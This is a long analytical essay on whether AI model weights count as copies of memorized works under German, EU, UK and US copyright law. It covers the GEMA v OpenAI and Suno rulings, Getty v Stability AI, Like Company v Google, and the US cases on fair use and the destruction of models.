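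Generating another track adds nothing to the weights, so the court was right that repetition is not steering. But more attempts make a chance resemblance more likely. Suppose each new setting of the same lyrics had a one in a thousand chance of resembling the original closely enough to convince a listener. The chance of at least one such track in 176 attempts would be about 16%. The true chance for the melody of a whole chorus is probably far lower, and agreement across six songs makes coincidence even less plausible. Still, an expert could have tested for coincidence by running the same procedure on songs published after Suno had trained the model.

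### How the second judgment relaxes the first

In the OpenAI case, the court described the models as taking over the lyrics "completely". In the Suno case, it required the weights to take over only part of a work's content, beyond the patterns a model normally extracts. The copy does not have to be exact, because audio models discard detail by design. The court treated what the model had taken from the song as more important than how much.

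In the Suno case, the court also accepted less reliable reproduction of the work. ChatGPT supplied the lyrics on simple request, while one of the six songs took Suno's model 176 attempts. If a prompt succeeds on average once in four tries, a user needs 11 tries for a 95% chance of a match, compared with 526 tries if it succeeds once in 176. Suno objected that a reproduction requires a stable storage state that can be located and read out repeatedly. The court thought that someone with full access to the weights could meet this condition, and added that the reproduction right doesn't require repeatable output anyway.

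Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to test whether a work can be extracted straightforwardly, and a song that appears once in 176 tries would be a difficult case under that test. In Munich, the number of tries hardly affects whether a copy exists, though it did affect which of the author's rights Suno had infringed.

The court compared the model with two file formats to explain why scattered and incomplete data can still be a copy. An MP3 file permanently drops sounds that people would barely notice, but it still holds the song. A progressively stored JPEG spreads the information about each part of the picture through the file. The comparisons fairly answer the arguments that the weights lose detail and that no particular weight holds the tune. They do not account for the model's unreliable output, since an MP3 player produces the same song every time and needs no lyrics from the listener.

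### Offering the model to the public

The novel part of the Suno judgment concerns GEMA's argument that offering the music generator was itself an infringement, whether or not a particular user ever got one of the six songs out of it.

The obvious basis for the claim was the right of making available to the public, which covers works that people can access at a place and time of their choosing. GEMA failed on this point because, on its own evidence, a user might need 176 attempts to get a song and so could not call it up whenever she liked. The court turned instead to the general right of communication to the public, for which German law gives a non-exhaustive list of examples. By offering the model, Suno kept the memorized works ready for retrieval through its interface. It infringed the right as soon as it opened access, even if nobody retrieved a song.

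This holding applies only if the model has memorized the works and produces them in response to open-ended prompts. If the model produced the songs only when prompts steered it toward them, a court would have to assess the provider under the rules for intermediaries such as video platforms, and separately establish the provider's central role and intent. The Munich court also applied those criteria in the alternative and found that Suno met them. The wording of a claimant's prompts will therefore probably be a major point of dispute in later cases.

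The two orders differ considerably in scope:

| Act | Order against OpenAI | Order against Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the works for training | Not included | Forbidden, for training in the United States |
| Reproducing them in the model | Forbidden | Forbidden, in Germany |
| Offering the model to the public | Not included | Forbidden, in Germany |
| Reproducing them in output | Forbidden | Forbidden, in Germany |

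A provider could respond to the rule on reproduction in the model by moving its weights to a foreign server, and still serve German users. The ban on offering the model appears to prevent this, because Suno would still be offering it to the public in Germany. As with OpenAI, the ban is tied to particular works, so it does not stop Suno from offering a model that has not memorized them. The claim concerned versions 3.5 and 4, and the court left open whether the order also covers later versions, which is to be decided at the enforcement stage.

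The most unusual part of the Suno judgment is its ban on training in the United States. A German rule lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court, and the Munich judges used it to take jurisdiction over copying in the United States. They applied US law to that copying and rejected Suno's fair use defence, but left open whether the weights are copies under US law. It is uncertain whether an American court would enforce the ban.

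OpenAI and Suno run hosted models, but the Munich reasoning about reproduction would also apply to people who download open-weight models. Under that reasoning, a German company that saved Llama 3.1 70B to its own server would seem to be reproducing the first *Harry Potter* novel, even if it never prompted the model for any of the text.

### Reconstruction and storage

Critics say the court mistook the ability to reconstruct a work for possession of a copy. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that a language model holds statistical relationships, and that the OpenAI judgment treats the mere possibility of rebuilding a lyric from them as infringement, even if the model contains no physical copy. He proposes recognizing a copy only when people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. Otherwise, he warns, courts will return to debating whether a link is a copy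 of the page it leads to.

The court would not accept his description of what it did. It found that the lyrics were physically fixed, based on the model's ability to reproduce them. The disagreement is about whether anything more is needed once a model reliably produces a long text that was not in the prompt. The comparison with a link is weak here because a link leads to a copy somewhere else, while a language model can produce the chorus without access to another source.

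Wyczik also infers from models' limited capacity that they cannot store entire works verbatim. He cites an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with a billion weights could hold some 450 megabytes. That is enough for more than 200,000 lyrics of 2,000 characters each, so, as with novels, the limit on total storage is little evidence of whether a model contains nine particular songs.

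Wyczik's criticism of the evidence is better. The court inferred a copy from fragments as short as a 25-word chorus, and a model is most likely to produce short passages without having memorized them. He wants claimants to show how often an extraction succeeds, how long a passage the model can sustain and what probability it assigns to the text. The demand is practical because OpenAI could compute those probabilities from its own weights, but the task would fall to OpenAI, which has the least reason to volunteer the results.

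His normal-use test would not necessarily protect OpenAI either, because asking a chatbot for the chorus of a named song is ordinary use. Suno would have the better argument under his test, since it is less ordinary to enter the complete lyrics of "Rasputin" and generate track after track until one sounds right.

Wyczik sees another ground of appeal in the EU's exception for the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material". The court rejected the exception because it thought the other material must itself be a work, and a model is not one. Wyczik notes that the directive says "material", and that the French and German versions are just as broad. He thinks rare and unintended copies in the weights could qualify, since developers do not aim to make their models memorize songs.

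Other critics would regulate how people use the weights rather than the weights themselves. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that most evidence of regurgitation shows users coaxing unlawful output from a neutral tool with very specific prompts. It would hold those users primarily responsible and require providers to take reasonable precautions, such as filtering and removing duplicates. A provider with good safeguards could then keep a model that had memorized songs. The paper's description of coaxing fits GEMA's long series of identical prompts better than its request for a chorus, which any fan might have typed.

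An English judge reached the opposite result on Stable Diffusion a week before the OpenAI ruling. Taylor Wessing attributes the difference mainly to evidence, because nobody in the English case showed that the model had memorized a protected photograph.

### The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company*

The Munich court saw no need to consult the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what the directives mean. A Hungarian court sent it questions in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

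*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes a dispute that began in July 2023, when a news site owned by Like Company reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for a summary. The answer described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, which the article did not mention. Like Company sued under the separate right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and claimed no copyright in the articles.

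Two of the Hungarian court's four questions concerned the training of language models. Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer them, according to the Court's press release on the opinion (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026), because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication. He still discussed the questions for completeness, and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

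He attached limits similar to those in the Suno judgment. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, and he accepts robots.txt, the file that sets out what automated crawlers may collect from a website, as one. A reservation in a site's terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

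*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the use of works for training as involving acts of reproduction. Szpunar discusses the trained model separately, in the part of the case he considers hypothetical, where he warns that his views are sometimes only provisional and that he may refine them later. The Court could adopt his proposal in full without deciding whether weights can be a copy. Verfassungsblog (2025) had predicted in July 2025 that the Court would probably be able to avoid that question.

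Most of his firm advice concerns articles that Gemini fetches from the web while preparing an answer, which do not have to be in the weights. The chatbot is allowed to repeat the facts. It can make a legally relevant reproduction if it evades a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. The dolphin summary probably did not go that far.

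His approach to liability is more lenient than the Munich court's. A provider is responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against such use. Good filters could therefore protect a provider from liability for answers built on retrieved articles, but they would not help against the Munich court's finding that the weights already contain the song.

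The opinion does not bind the judges, who had begun deliberating by early November 2026 without setting a date for judgment. The German cases were also unsettled. OpenAI had decided to appeal by 12 December 2025, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected the appeal to centre on whether memorization counts as reproduction. Suno could appeal to the Munich Court of Appeal, where Conventus Law expected it to challenge the standard for memorization, the 176 prompts and the ban on training in America. In the summer of 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had a case pending on the text and data mining exception (I ZR 281/25), involving LAION, which produced the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. If the EU's Court of Justice declines to answer the training questions, as Szpunar advises, any ruling on the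 weights by a higher court is more likely to come in the OpenAI or Suno appeal.

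## Stable Diffusion as an imported "infringing copy": Getty Images v Stability AI

Under British copyright law, importing a pirated copy made abroad can be what lawyers call secondary infringement. If a foreign printer produces a pirated edition of a novel and a wholesaler ships it to Dover, the wholesaler has copied nothing, but he infringes section 22 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 by importing "an infringing copy", unless it is for his private and domestic use. Section 23 extends secondary infringement to anyone who possesses such a copy in the course of a business, sells it or distributes it.

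Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, divides the claim into three requirements. The defendant must have imported or dealt in the thing, it must be both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and the defendant must have known or had reason to believe that it was an infringing copy. Under section 27, an article is an infringing copy if "its making constituted an infringement". An imported article also qualifies if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, even if it was lawful where it was made.

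The photo agency Getty Images tried to use this rule against Stability AI, the English company behind Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled in the High Court of Justice on 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, that the model's weights were an "article" but not an "infringing copy".

### The claims Getty dropped

Getty's original case, begun in January 2023, was much broader. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures to train the model, that some of the model's output copied them, and that Stability had infringed its database rights. Getty dropped all three claims shortly before closing submissions.

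Getty's training claim failed because UK copyright doesn't cover copying on foreign servers. Academics in Munich and Heidelberg had developed the underlying method, and Stability gave two of them access to a cluster of Amazon servers outside the UK. Stability admitted that at least some of Getty's pictures were in the training data, but after the witnesses had testified, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain.

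Getty gave up the output claim because Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it wanted from the court. The database claim depended on the other two. When the judge dismissed the abandoned claims, she had the order record how they had ended, so nobody could suggest the court had decided them. The case therefore sets no precedent on whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright.

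TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes it as ironic that Britain's much weaker exception for text and data mining gives rightsholders more protection on paper but is also why they cannot sue for direct infringement. It suggests that a more generous exception would bring training to Britain and under the jurisdiction of its courts. But the same exception would give developers a defence to many of the resulting claims, so rightsholders would gain only where a developer had broken the exception's conditions.

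### A downloaded file as an "article"

Stability argued that an article must be a tangible object, which would rule out weights that people download over the internet. It cited a judicial dictionary whose entries for "article" all concerned physical things, and a case about when a shipment of shoes counts as imported. Getty replied that people also speak of newspaper articles and articles of a constitution.

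Smith thought the word "article" meant little on its own and looked at the definition of copying in section 17 of the Act, which includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 the medium would have been a floppy disk or magnetic tape, but English courts generally treat a statute as "always speaking", meaning that they apply its words to technology that Parliament could not have foreseen. Smith concluded that an electronic copy in cloud storage could be an infringing copy and therefore an article, because otherwise authors would lose this protection whenever a dealer handled copies electronically.

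The judge described the cloud as having "no physical instantiation". This is wrong, since every file in the cloud is stored on a drive in a data centre, but the mistake probably doesn't affect the result. No physical object crosses the border during a download, but the download leaves a new copy on a drive in Britain, and she held that this amounts to importation. The rule can therefore apply to weights even though they almost never pass through customs.

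### Whether an infringing copy must contain the work

Getty relied on the words "its making". To train Stable Diffusion, Stability had to copy Getty's photographs into Amazon's storage and then into the memory of the graphics processors. Repeated exposure to them changed the weights, so Getty argued that the copying was part of making the weights. It said the same copying would have infringed if Stability had done it in Britain, and that the finished weights were therefore an infringing copy. Getty did not claim that the model contained any of its photographs, so of the four grounds for treating weights like prohibited material, it was relying on the model's origin rather than its contents.

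Stability answered that an infringing copy must be a copy. It called Getty's reading "exorbitant" because that reading would apply British law to a model that was trained in the United States and had never contained any of the works.

Both sides drew on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held Sony's copyright data for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie held that the chip was an infringing copy only while it contained the data. Getty quoted his remark that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition". Smith took him to mean that an article doesn't have to keep the copy but must have contained one at some point. On that reasoning, the graphics processors that trained Stable Diffusion would briefly have been infringing copies if they had been in Britain. But the weights were a different article, and she found that they had never stored any of Getty's works.

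In paragraph 600, the central paragraph of the judgment, Smith called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". The model was not an infringing copy merely because Stability had copied photographs while making it. She added that the "making" of an intangible article means producing the record that eventually enters the country. Training determines what that record will contain, but it happens earlier and does not count as "making" the article.

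The wording of section 27 gives Getty a respectable argument, because it defines an infringing copy by how the article was made and does not mention its contents. But the argument is hard to limit. An illustrator abroad might photocopy a thousand photographs of horses without permission, keep them beside her while she works, and draw a horse that resembles none of them. If unlawful copying during the making of an article is enough, her drawing is an infringing copy of all thousand photographs. Stability's reading avoids that result.

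Smith's answer to Getty's argument about the purpose of the Act is less persuasive. Getty said that the import rule exists to stop people from infringing abroad and bringing the results into Britain. She replied that Parliament cannot have intended the rule to cover a model that is not an infringing copy, but the parties disputed whether the model was one.

### What the court knew about memorization

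Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion had memorized its works, so the court heard mostly general evidence about memorization. One expert, Professor Brox, compared the size of the LAION-5B image collection, about 220 terabytes, with that of the weights file for the first versions of Stable Diffusion, 3.44 gigabytes. He concluded that the file could not hold all the training images.

This capacity argument is also weak against a claim about one photograph, as it is for one novel. The 5.85 billion images listed in LAION-5B average about 38 kilobytes each, roughly 1/90,000 of the size of the weights file. Stability did not dispute that it had trained several versions of Stable Diffusion on 17 works that Getty had named, and all 17 would easily have fitted in the file.

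The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to pictures in its training data. According to a technical primer that both sides accepted, the main cause is presumed to be duplicate images in that data. Outside the case, researchers had already extracted the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz from the model. But the court had no evidence that the model had memorized any work whose copyright Getty was asserting. Smith's finding that the weights never contained a copy therefore applies to Getty's works, and doesn't settle whether the weights contain copies of other people's works.

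The model had learned Getty's watermark, though, and sometimes added a distorted version of it to new pictures. According to the primer, training is most efficient when many examples share a pattern, and a logo stamped on huge numbers of photographs is such a pattern. In an internal chat in February 2023, Stability staff described watermarked images as "half the data". Getty won a limited trade mark claim over the watermarks in some of the output, but those watermarks did not prove that the weights held a particular photograph.

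The Munich court's judgment against Suno contradicts the English one less directly than The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) claims, because both courts made the result depend on whether the weights contained the work. They reached different results mostly because the evidence differed. In Munich, GEMA produced recognizable lyrics and melodies from the models, while in London Getty conceded that the weights did not contain its works. GEMA also relied on the ordinary reproduction right, so it did not need to show importation or knowledge. Smith accepted that diffusion models learn statistics instead of storing their data, whereas the Munich judges thought that the name for the process did not matter if the model could reproduce the song. Smith might have reached the same conclusion if she had been shown a memorized photograph, but she did not say whether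 the ability to reproduce a picture is enough to prove that the weights store it.

### The same weights on a foreign server

Smith also decided how the rest of the test would apply, in case a higher court disagreed with her about infringing copies. Stability had offered the weights of versions 2.x and XL on the download site Hugging Face, and people in Britain had downloaded them many times, perhaps millions. She found that those downloads were imports and that Stability had distributed the files in the course of business.

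Smith also found that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that somebody had scraped the training data from the web without the copyright owners' consent. In an internal chat in June 2022, participants including the chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had discussed removing watermarks from the data and whether they might have to train only on public-domain material. On Getty's reading of "infringing copy", Stability would therefore have lost on these versions.

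Stability's hosted service, DreamStudio, ran the model on servers outside the UK and sent users only the finished pictures. Getty accepted that this involved no import, and Smith said that providing software remotely could never be secondary infringement. Even a complete victory for Getty would therefore not have affected DreamStudio, which was the more popular way to use the model. By October 2022 DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, according to Mostaque, while Stability put downloads of the open version at over 200,000.

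The table compares the two readings for a single photograph in the training data. The High Court did not have to decide the case in the second row, so that entry is an inference from its reasoning.

| What happens in Britain | High Court's reading | Getty's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Someone downloads a model that has not memorized the photograph | No infringing copy | Import of an infringing copy |
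| Someone downloads a model that has memorized the photograph | Probably import of an infringing copy | Import of an infringing copy |
| Someone uses either model on a foreign server | No import | No import |

Stability offered Stable Diffusion XL both as a download and through its own servers. Suppose two designers in Leeds use it to make the same picture, one on her own computer and the other through Stability's servers abroad. On Getty's reading, only the first has imported anything, although both used the same weights. A developer could avoid the rule by not publishing its weights and keeping its servers outside Britain. The Munich court closed a similar gap for memorized songs by treating the offer of a model to the German public as an infringement in itself.

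Getty's reading would also affect businesses that had no part in the training, and British copyright law would come close to treating the file as contraband when they held it. The first designer's employer would possess an infringing copy in the course of a business, and once a court had ruled against Stable Diffusion, the employer could hardly deny having reason to believe the copy was infringing. A hobbyist who kept the same file at home would not be liable, because section 22 exempts private imports and section 23 covers possession only in the course of a business.

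How much a model had memorized would no longer matter either. If copying *Sandman Slim* for training would have infringed in Britain, Kadrey could rely on the import rule as easily as J. K. Rowling, even though his novel is almost impossible to extract from Llama. On Smith's reading, he would probably have no claim over the weights.

### The appeal

In a second ruling on 16 December, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and thought it could matter for software generally. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. By then Stability had retired every version of the model in the case, so the appeal matters mainly for other models that people in Britain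 can download.

The case went to the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026. Getty had to persuade the judges to reverse Smith's ruling that an infringing copy must contain the work. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* is right about the appeal's limits, because Getty had permission to appeal only on its secondary infringement claim, not on the training and output claims it had abandoned.

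If Smith's reading stands, a photographer who could extract one of her own pictures from a downloadable model could still use the import rule. She would argue, as GEMA did, that the model contains a copy of the work, and Smith's ruling on articles would let her treat each British download as an import.

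## US copyright law: when a court may destroy a model

The *New York Times* has asked a US federal court to order the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models under section 503 of the Copyright Act. Neither the Munich court nor the English court ordered a model destroyed. To grant the request, a judge would have to find that the weights are an infringing copy of the newspaper's articles or a means of making such copies, and then decide that destruction is reasonable.

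### The power to impound and destroy

Section 101 of the Act defines copies as "material objects, other than phonorecords, in which a work is fixed". (Phonorecords are the equivalent for sound recordings.) People must be able to perceive, reproduce or communicate the work from the object, with or without a machine, for more than a "transitory duration". A hard drive is a material object and can store weights for years, so the dispute is whether it holds the work or only numbers from which a program can sometimes produce it.

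The wording of section 101 doesn't settle this. That section treats a work as fixed when someone embodies it "by or under the authority of the author". Lemley and Cooper point out that, taken literally, this means no copy ever infringes, because authorized copies are lawful and unauthorized ones don't meet the definition of a copy. Courts have ignored the problem for decades. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges will have to rely partly on the law's purpose when applying it to weights.

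While a case is pending, a court may impound allegedly infringing copies, equipment for making them and business records, according to OpenJurist's *17 USC 503*. The court cannot order destruction until the final judgment. It may then order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of plates, molds, film negatives and "other articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced", according to FindLaw's *17 U.S.C. § 503*.

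This second category could cover a model that is not itself a copy. Suppose a judge accepts that OpenAI's weights hold only the ingredients of an article, but finds that ChatGPT has given users the article almost word for word. Those answers are infringing copies, and the model produced them. The newspaper could then ask for the model's destruction without proving that the weights contained the article. Lemley and Cooper say that a model from which anyone can easily get a whole book holds, if not a copy, "near-perfect blueprints for the making of a copy", and blueprints fit the second category at least as well as the first.

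Without some limit, though, the second category would also cover photocopiers. The listed examples suggest a narrower meaning, because courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. A printing plate or a film negative reproduces one particular work, whereas a photocopier reproduces whatever somebody puts on the glass. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison between a model and a general-purpose copying machine such as a video recorder, because a model is much better at generating some outputs than others. Llama 3.1 70B resembles a negative of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* but not of *Sandman Slim*, so Kadrey would probably gain little from the second category.

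Even if a model falls into one of the categories, the judge doesn't have to order its destruction. The previous statute provided only for delivering infringing articles up for destruction. Congress wanted a more flexible remedy, according to the committee report in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), which mentions selling the articles as an alternative. Sale makes more sense for pirated paperbacks than for weights, since selling the weights would put the infringing copy into someone else's hands. A judge might instead require filters or a new model trained without the work. Lemley and Cooper see good equitable reasons not to destroy models.

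The law leaves less discretion at the border. Section 602 of the Act prohibits importing copies whose making infringed copyright, or would have infringed it if US law had applied, with exceptions such as a single copy for the importer's private use. Under section 603, customs officers can seize such copies, and the government must destroy any that are forfeited. The rule resembles the British one that Getty relied on, but it applies only to "copies", so an argument based purely on how a developer trained the model would be harder to make. The rule also matters less in practice, because anyone who downloads weights to an American server makes a new copy in the United States, which the ordinary reproduction right already covers.

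### Three views of what the weights contain

American courts have generally rejected the argument that a model infringes copyright just because of what it was trained on. Authors suing Meta claimed that its Llama models were derivative works (adaptations, such as translations or films) because the models could not function without information extracted from their books. The judge called this "nonsensical" in November 2023. A derivative work has to be substantially similar to the original, so plaintiffs who claim that the weights themselves infringe need to show that the weights contain their work.

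The *Times*'s complaint includes an exchange in which GPT-4 continued the text of the newspaper's investigation of New York's taxi industry for several hundred words. The output differed from the article in a few places, for example by dropping "signature" from "its signature yellow cabs" and leaving out a passage about Mayor Bill de Blasio. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model into producing such text. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's view, even before any customer used GPT-4, it was a copy of whatever it had memorized. They express no opinion on whether such copies infringe or how courts should decide the pending cases.

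Their definition requires only that the chance of producing a text be high enough to rule out coincidence, so it covers even the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B would produce once in 10²¹ tries. It would be odd to say that a reader can "perceive" those passages from the model's weights, even with the aid of a machine.

Lemley and Cooper accept the same technical account (Cooper is an author of both papers), but expect courts to use a narrower legal meaning of "copy". They consider a work that appears once in a thousand tries. They argue that the other 999 outputs were surely not stored in the model beforehand, because a file small enough for one computer would then contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the model creates those 999 when prompted, it seems inconsistent to say that the thousandth was already stored.

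They also give the best reply to the argument about the 999 other outputs. The memorized text might have a probability of one in a thousand while each alternative has one in a hundred million. The text would then be 100,000 times more likely than any alternative, and only training on the work can explain the difference. The argument is therefore weak. A better reason for requiring easy extraction is that the Act defines a copy by what people can get from it.

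Neither of the nearest precedents settles the matter. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, a federal appeals court held that a garden changes too much to count as fixed, a ruling Lemley and Cooper think goes too far. In *Micro Star v. FormGen*, another appeals court held that new map files for a video game infringed because the game used them to assemble its own artwork into new levels. But that artwork was already stored in the game, while the question about a model is whether it stores the protected text at all.

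The Lemley and Cooper test is difficult to apply in practice because ease of extraction depends on software outside the file. If a passage has a one in a thousand chance under random sampling but every alternative is much less likely, beam search may return it on every run. The same weights then contain a copy for someone who uses beam search, but perhaps not for someone who samples. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that the answer may change as extraction methods improve. A developer could therefore publish weights from which nobody can readily extract a novel, and find two years later that the weights count as an infringing copy because search programs have improved.

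They call the likely outcome unsatisfying as policy. Ideally, they would remove the word "reproduced" from the definition so that only copies that reach people count, which could include a model's output but not the model itself. They don't recommend asking Congress for this, because they fear that industry lobbying would make the Act worse. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

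Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, also want the law to focus on output, but think that existing law already supports that approach. They argue that extraction doesn't by itself prove that a model holds a copy. Courts dealing with earlier technology cared about whether people could retrieve a work, so an encrypted PDF of a book is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key, although it contains all the information in the book. They also compare extraction to studies that reconstruct pictures from brain scans. The scans carry information about what a person saw, but nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

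The encrypted PDF is a good analogy for text that appears once in 10²¹ tries, and Lemley and Cooper would probably agree that the model holds no copy of such text in the legal sense. The analogy fits the first *Harry Potter* novel badly, because the key to that text is a few characters from its opening line. Lemley and Cooper point out a different flaw in the comparison with brain scans. A separate system, itself trained on images, turns the scan into a picture and fills in the gaps, but no second system supplies missing text when Llama produces a novel.

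Haviv and colleagues also object that researchers often prompt a model with part of the book they hope to extract. That is a fair criticism of careless experiments, but tests on books published after training show that a prompt alone can extract little of the text. OpenAI could make more use of their point that news articles that mainly report facts get "thin" copyright protection, which covers only literal or nearly literal copying. The taxi passage would still count as such copying, but a model that had retained only the facts of an investigation would not contain a copy of anything protected.

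The US Copyright Office took the broadest view in its 2025 report on AI training. By Lemley and Cooper's account, it said that because weights are fixed in a tangible medium, anything they contain is also a fixed copy, and it cited no case for this. The report doesn't bind courts. Its reasoning also doesn't settle the harder question of what the weights contain, since all three groups of scholars could agree that the file is stable and still disagree about its contents.

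### Liability for a copy that nobody sees

A memorized copy can infringe even if the text never appears in any output, because under American law a copy can infringe without being used. Lemley and Cooper cite an appeals court that calculated damages for software copies that had never been used. Memorizing a substantial fragment of a work is enough, but memorizing only a copyright notice is not.

Lemley and Cooper note that open-weight developers face larger claims. The extra cost may not rise in proportion to downloads, however, because a plaintiff who chooses statutory damages gets one award per work from each infringer, no matter how many copies that infringer made. But each company that downloads the model could be a separate defendant, and destroying the developer's own files would not affect the downloaded copies.

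Developers would have two main defenses. The first is that the copying is *de minimis*, or too trivial to count. Courts have excused films that briefly showed a copyrighted object in the background, such as a pinball machine, because viewers would hardly notice it. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a copy locked behind effective filters could be trivial in the same sense, though they admit this would extend the doctrine. The extension would mainly help providers of hosted models, widening the gap between them and open-weight developers.

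The other defense is fair use, which permits some copying without a license. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. A transformative use, meaning one that serves a new purpose, is more likely to qualify. Lemley and Cooper think that the reasons for treating training as transformative also apply to a memorized copy that only helps the model write other things. Unlike the training set, though, the model is usually a commercial product or the basis of one.

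### What American courts have decided

When Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026, no US court had ruled on whether weights are a copy of memorized works. No US court appears to have ordered the destruction of a generative model since then. The main cases have concerned copying before and during training.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that the company had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. He assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models had retained compressed copies of their books, and still ruled for Anthropic on training. The authors didn't allege that Claude had given infringing copies to users, so he did not have to decide whether a model that reproduces a book would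 also be protected.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies of them. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to delete or retrain any Claude model, and it left authors free to sue over Claude's output. Section 503 clearly applies to pirated e-books on a company server, whether or not it applies to model weights. But the settlement reflects only what the parties accepted, so it sets no precedent for letting a developer keep a model.

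Two days after Alsup's ruling, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also found that training was fair use, but the two judges disagreed about market harm. Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs* explains that Alsup rejected the idea that competition from new, non-infringing AI-generated text could count as harm. The *Kadrey* judge accepted the idea in principle but found that the plaintiffs had not proved such harm.

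On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against an AI developer in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters owns the legal research service Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of points of law in judicial opinions. A start-up called ROSS used thousands of headnotes to prepare about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions as possible answers. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company copied material to build a direct competitor.

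Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes how the court handled merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The criticism has some merit, because a headnote often follows the judge's language closely and has to state the law accurately.

The ruling gives little support to a request for destruction, even though ROSS lost on fair use. ROSS's system searched some ten million opinions, which nobody owns, and returned passages from them rather than generating text. The training memos were infringing copies, but the finished system couldn't show users a headnote, so it would be hard to call the system a copy of one or an article for making such copies. A plaintiff can therefore win on training and still have no claim to the model under section 503. The appeal concerned only originality and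 fair use, so the Third Circuit did not consider remedies.

*New York Times v. OpenAI* could bring the question of destruction before a judge more directly. In its complaint, filed in December 2023, the Times asks the court to order the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works". The suit is now one of about a dozen grouped before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, and both sides have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag expects the litigation to produce the first ruling anywhere on AI training claims by news publishers.

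OpenAI stresses that ChatGPT rarely repeats an article. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The low rate is relevant to how much the newspapers were harmed, since few people seem to be reading the *Times* this way. But it is poor evidence about what the weights contain, because most users never ask for an old article and OpenAI's filters may stop those who do.

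The federal government supports OpenAI's fair use defense and argues against broad liability for developers who train on copyrighted texts, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. Rijo reports that it thinks training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. If Stein agreed, the case for destroying the models would be weak, because the text in those answers comes from the web rather than from the models' weights.

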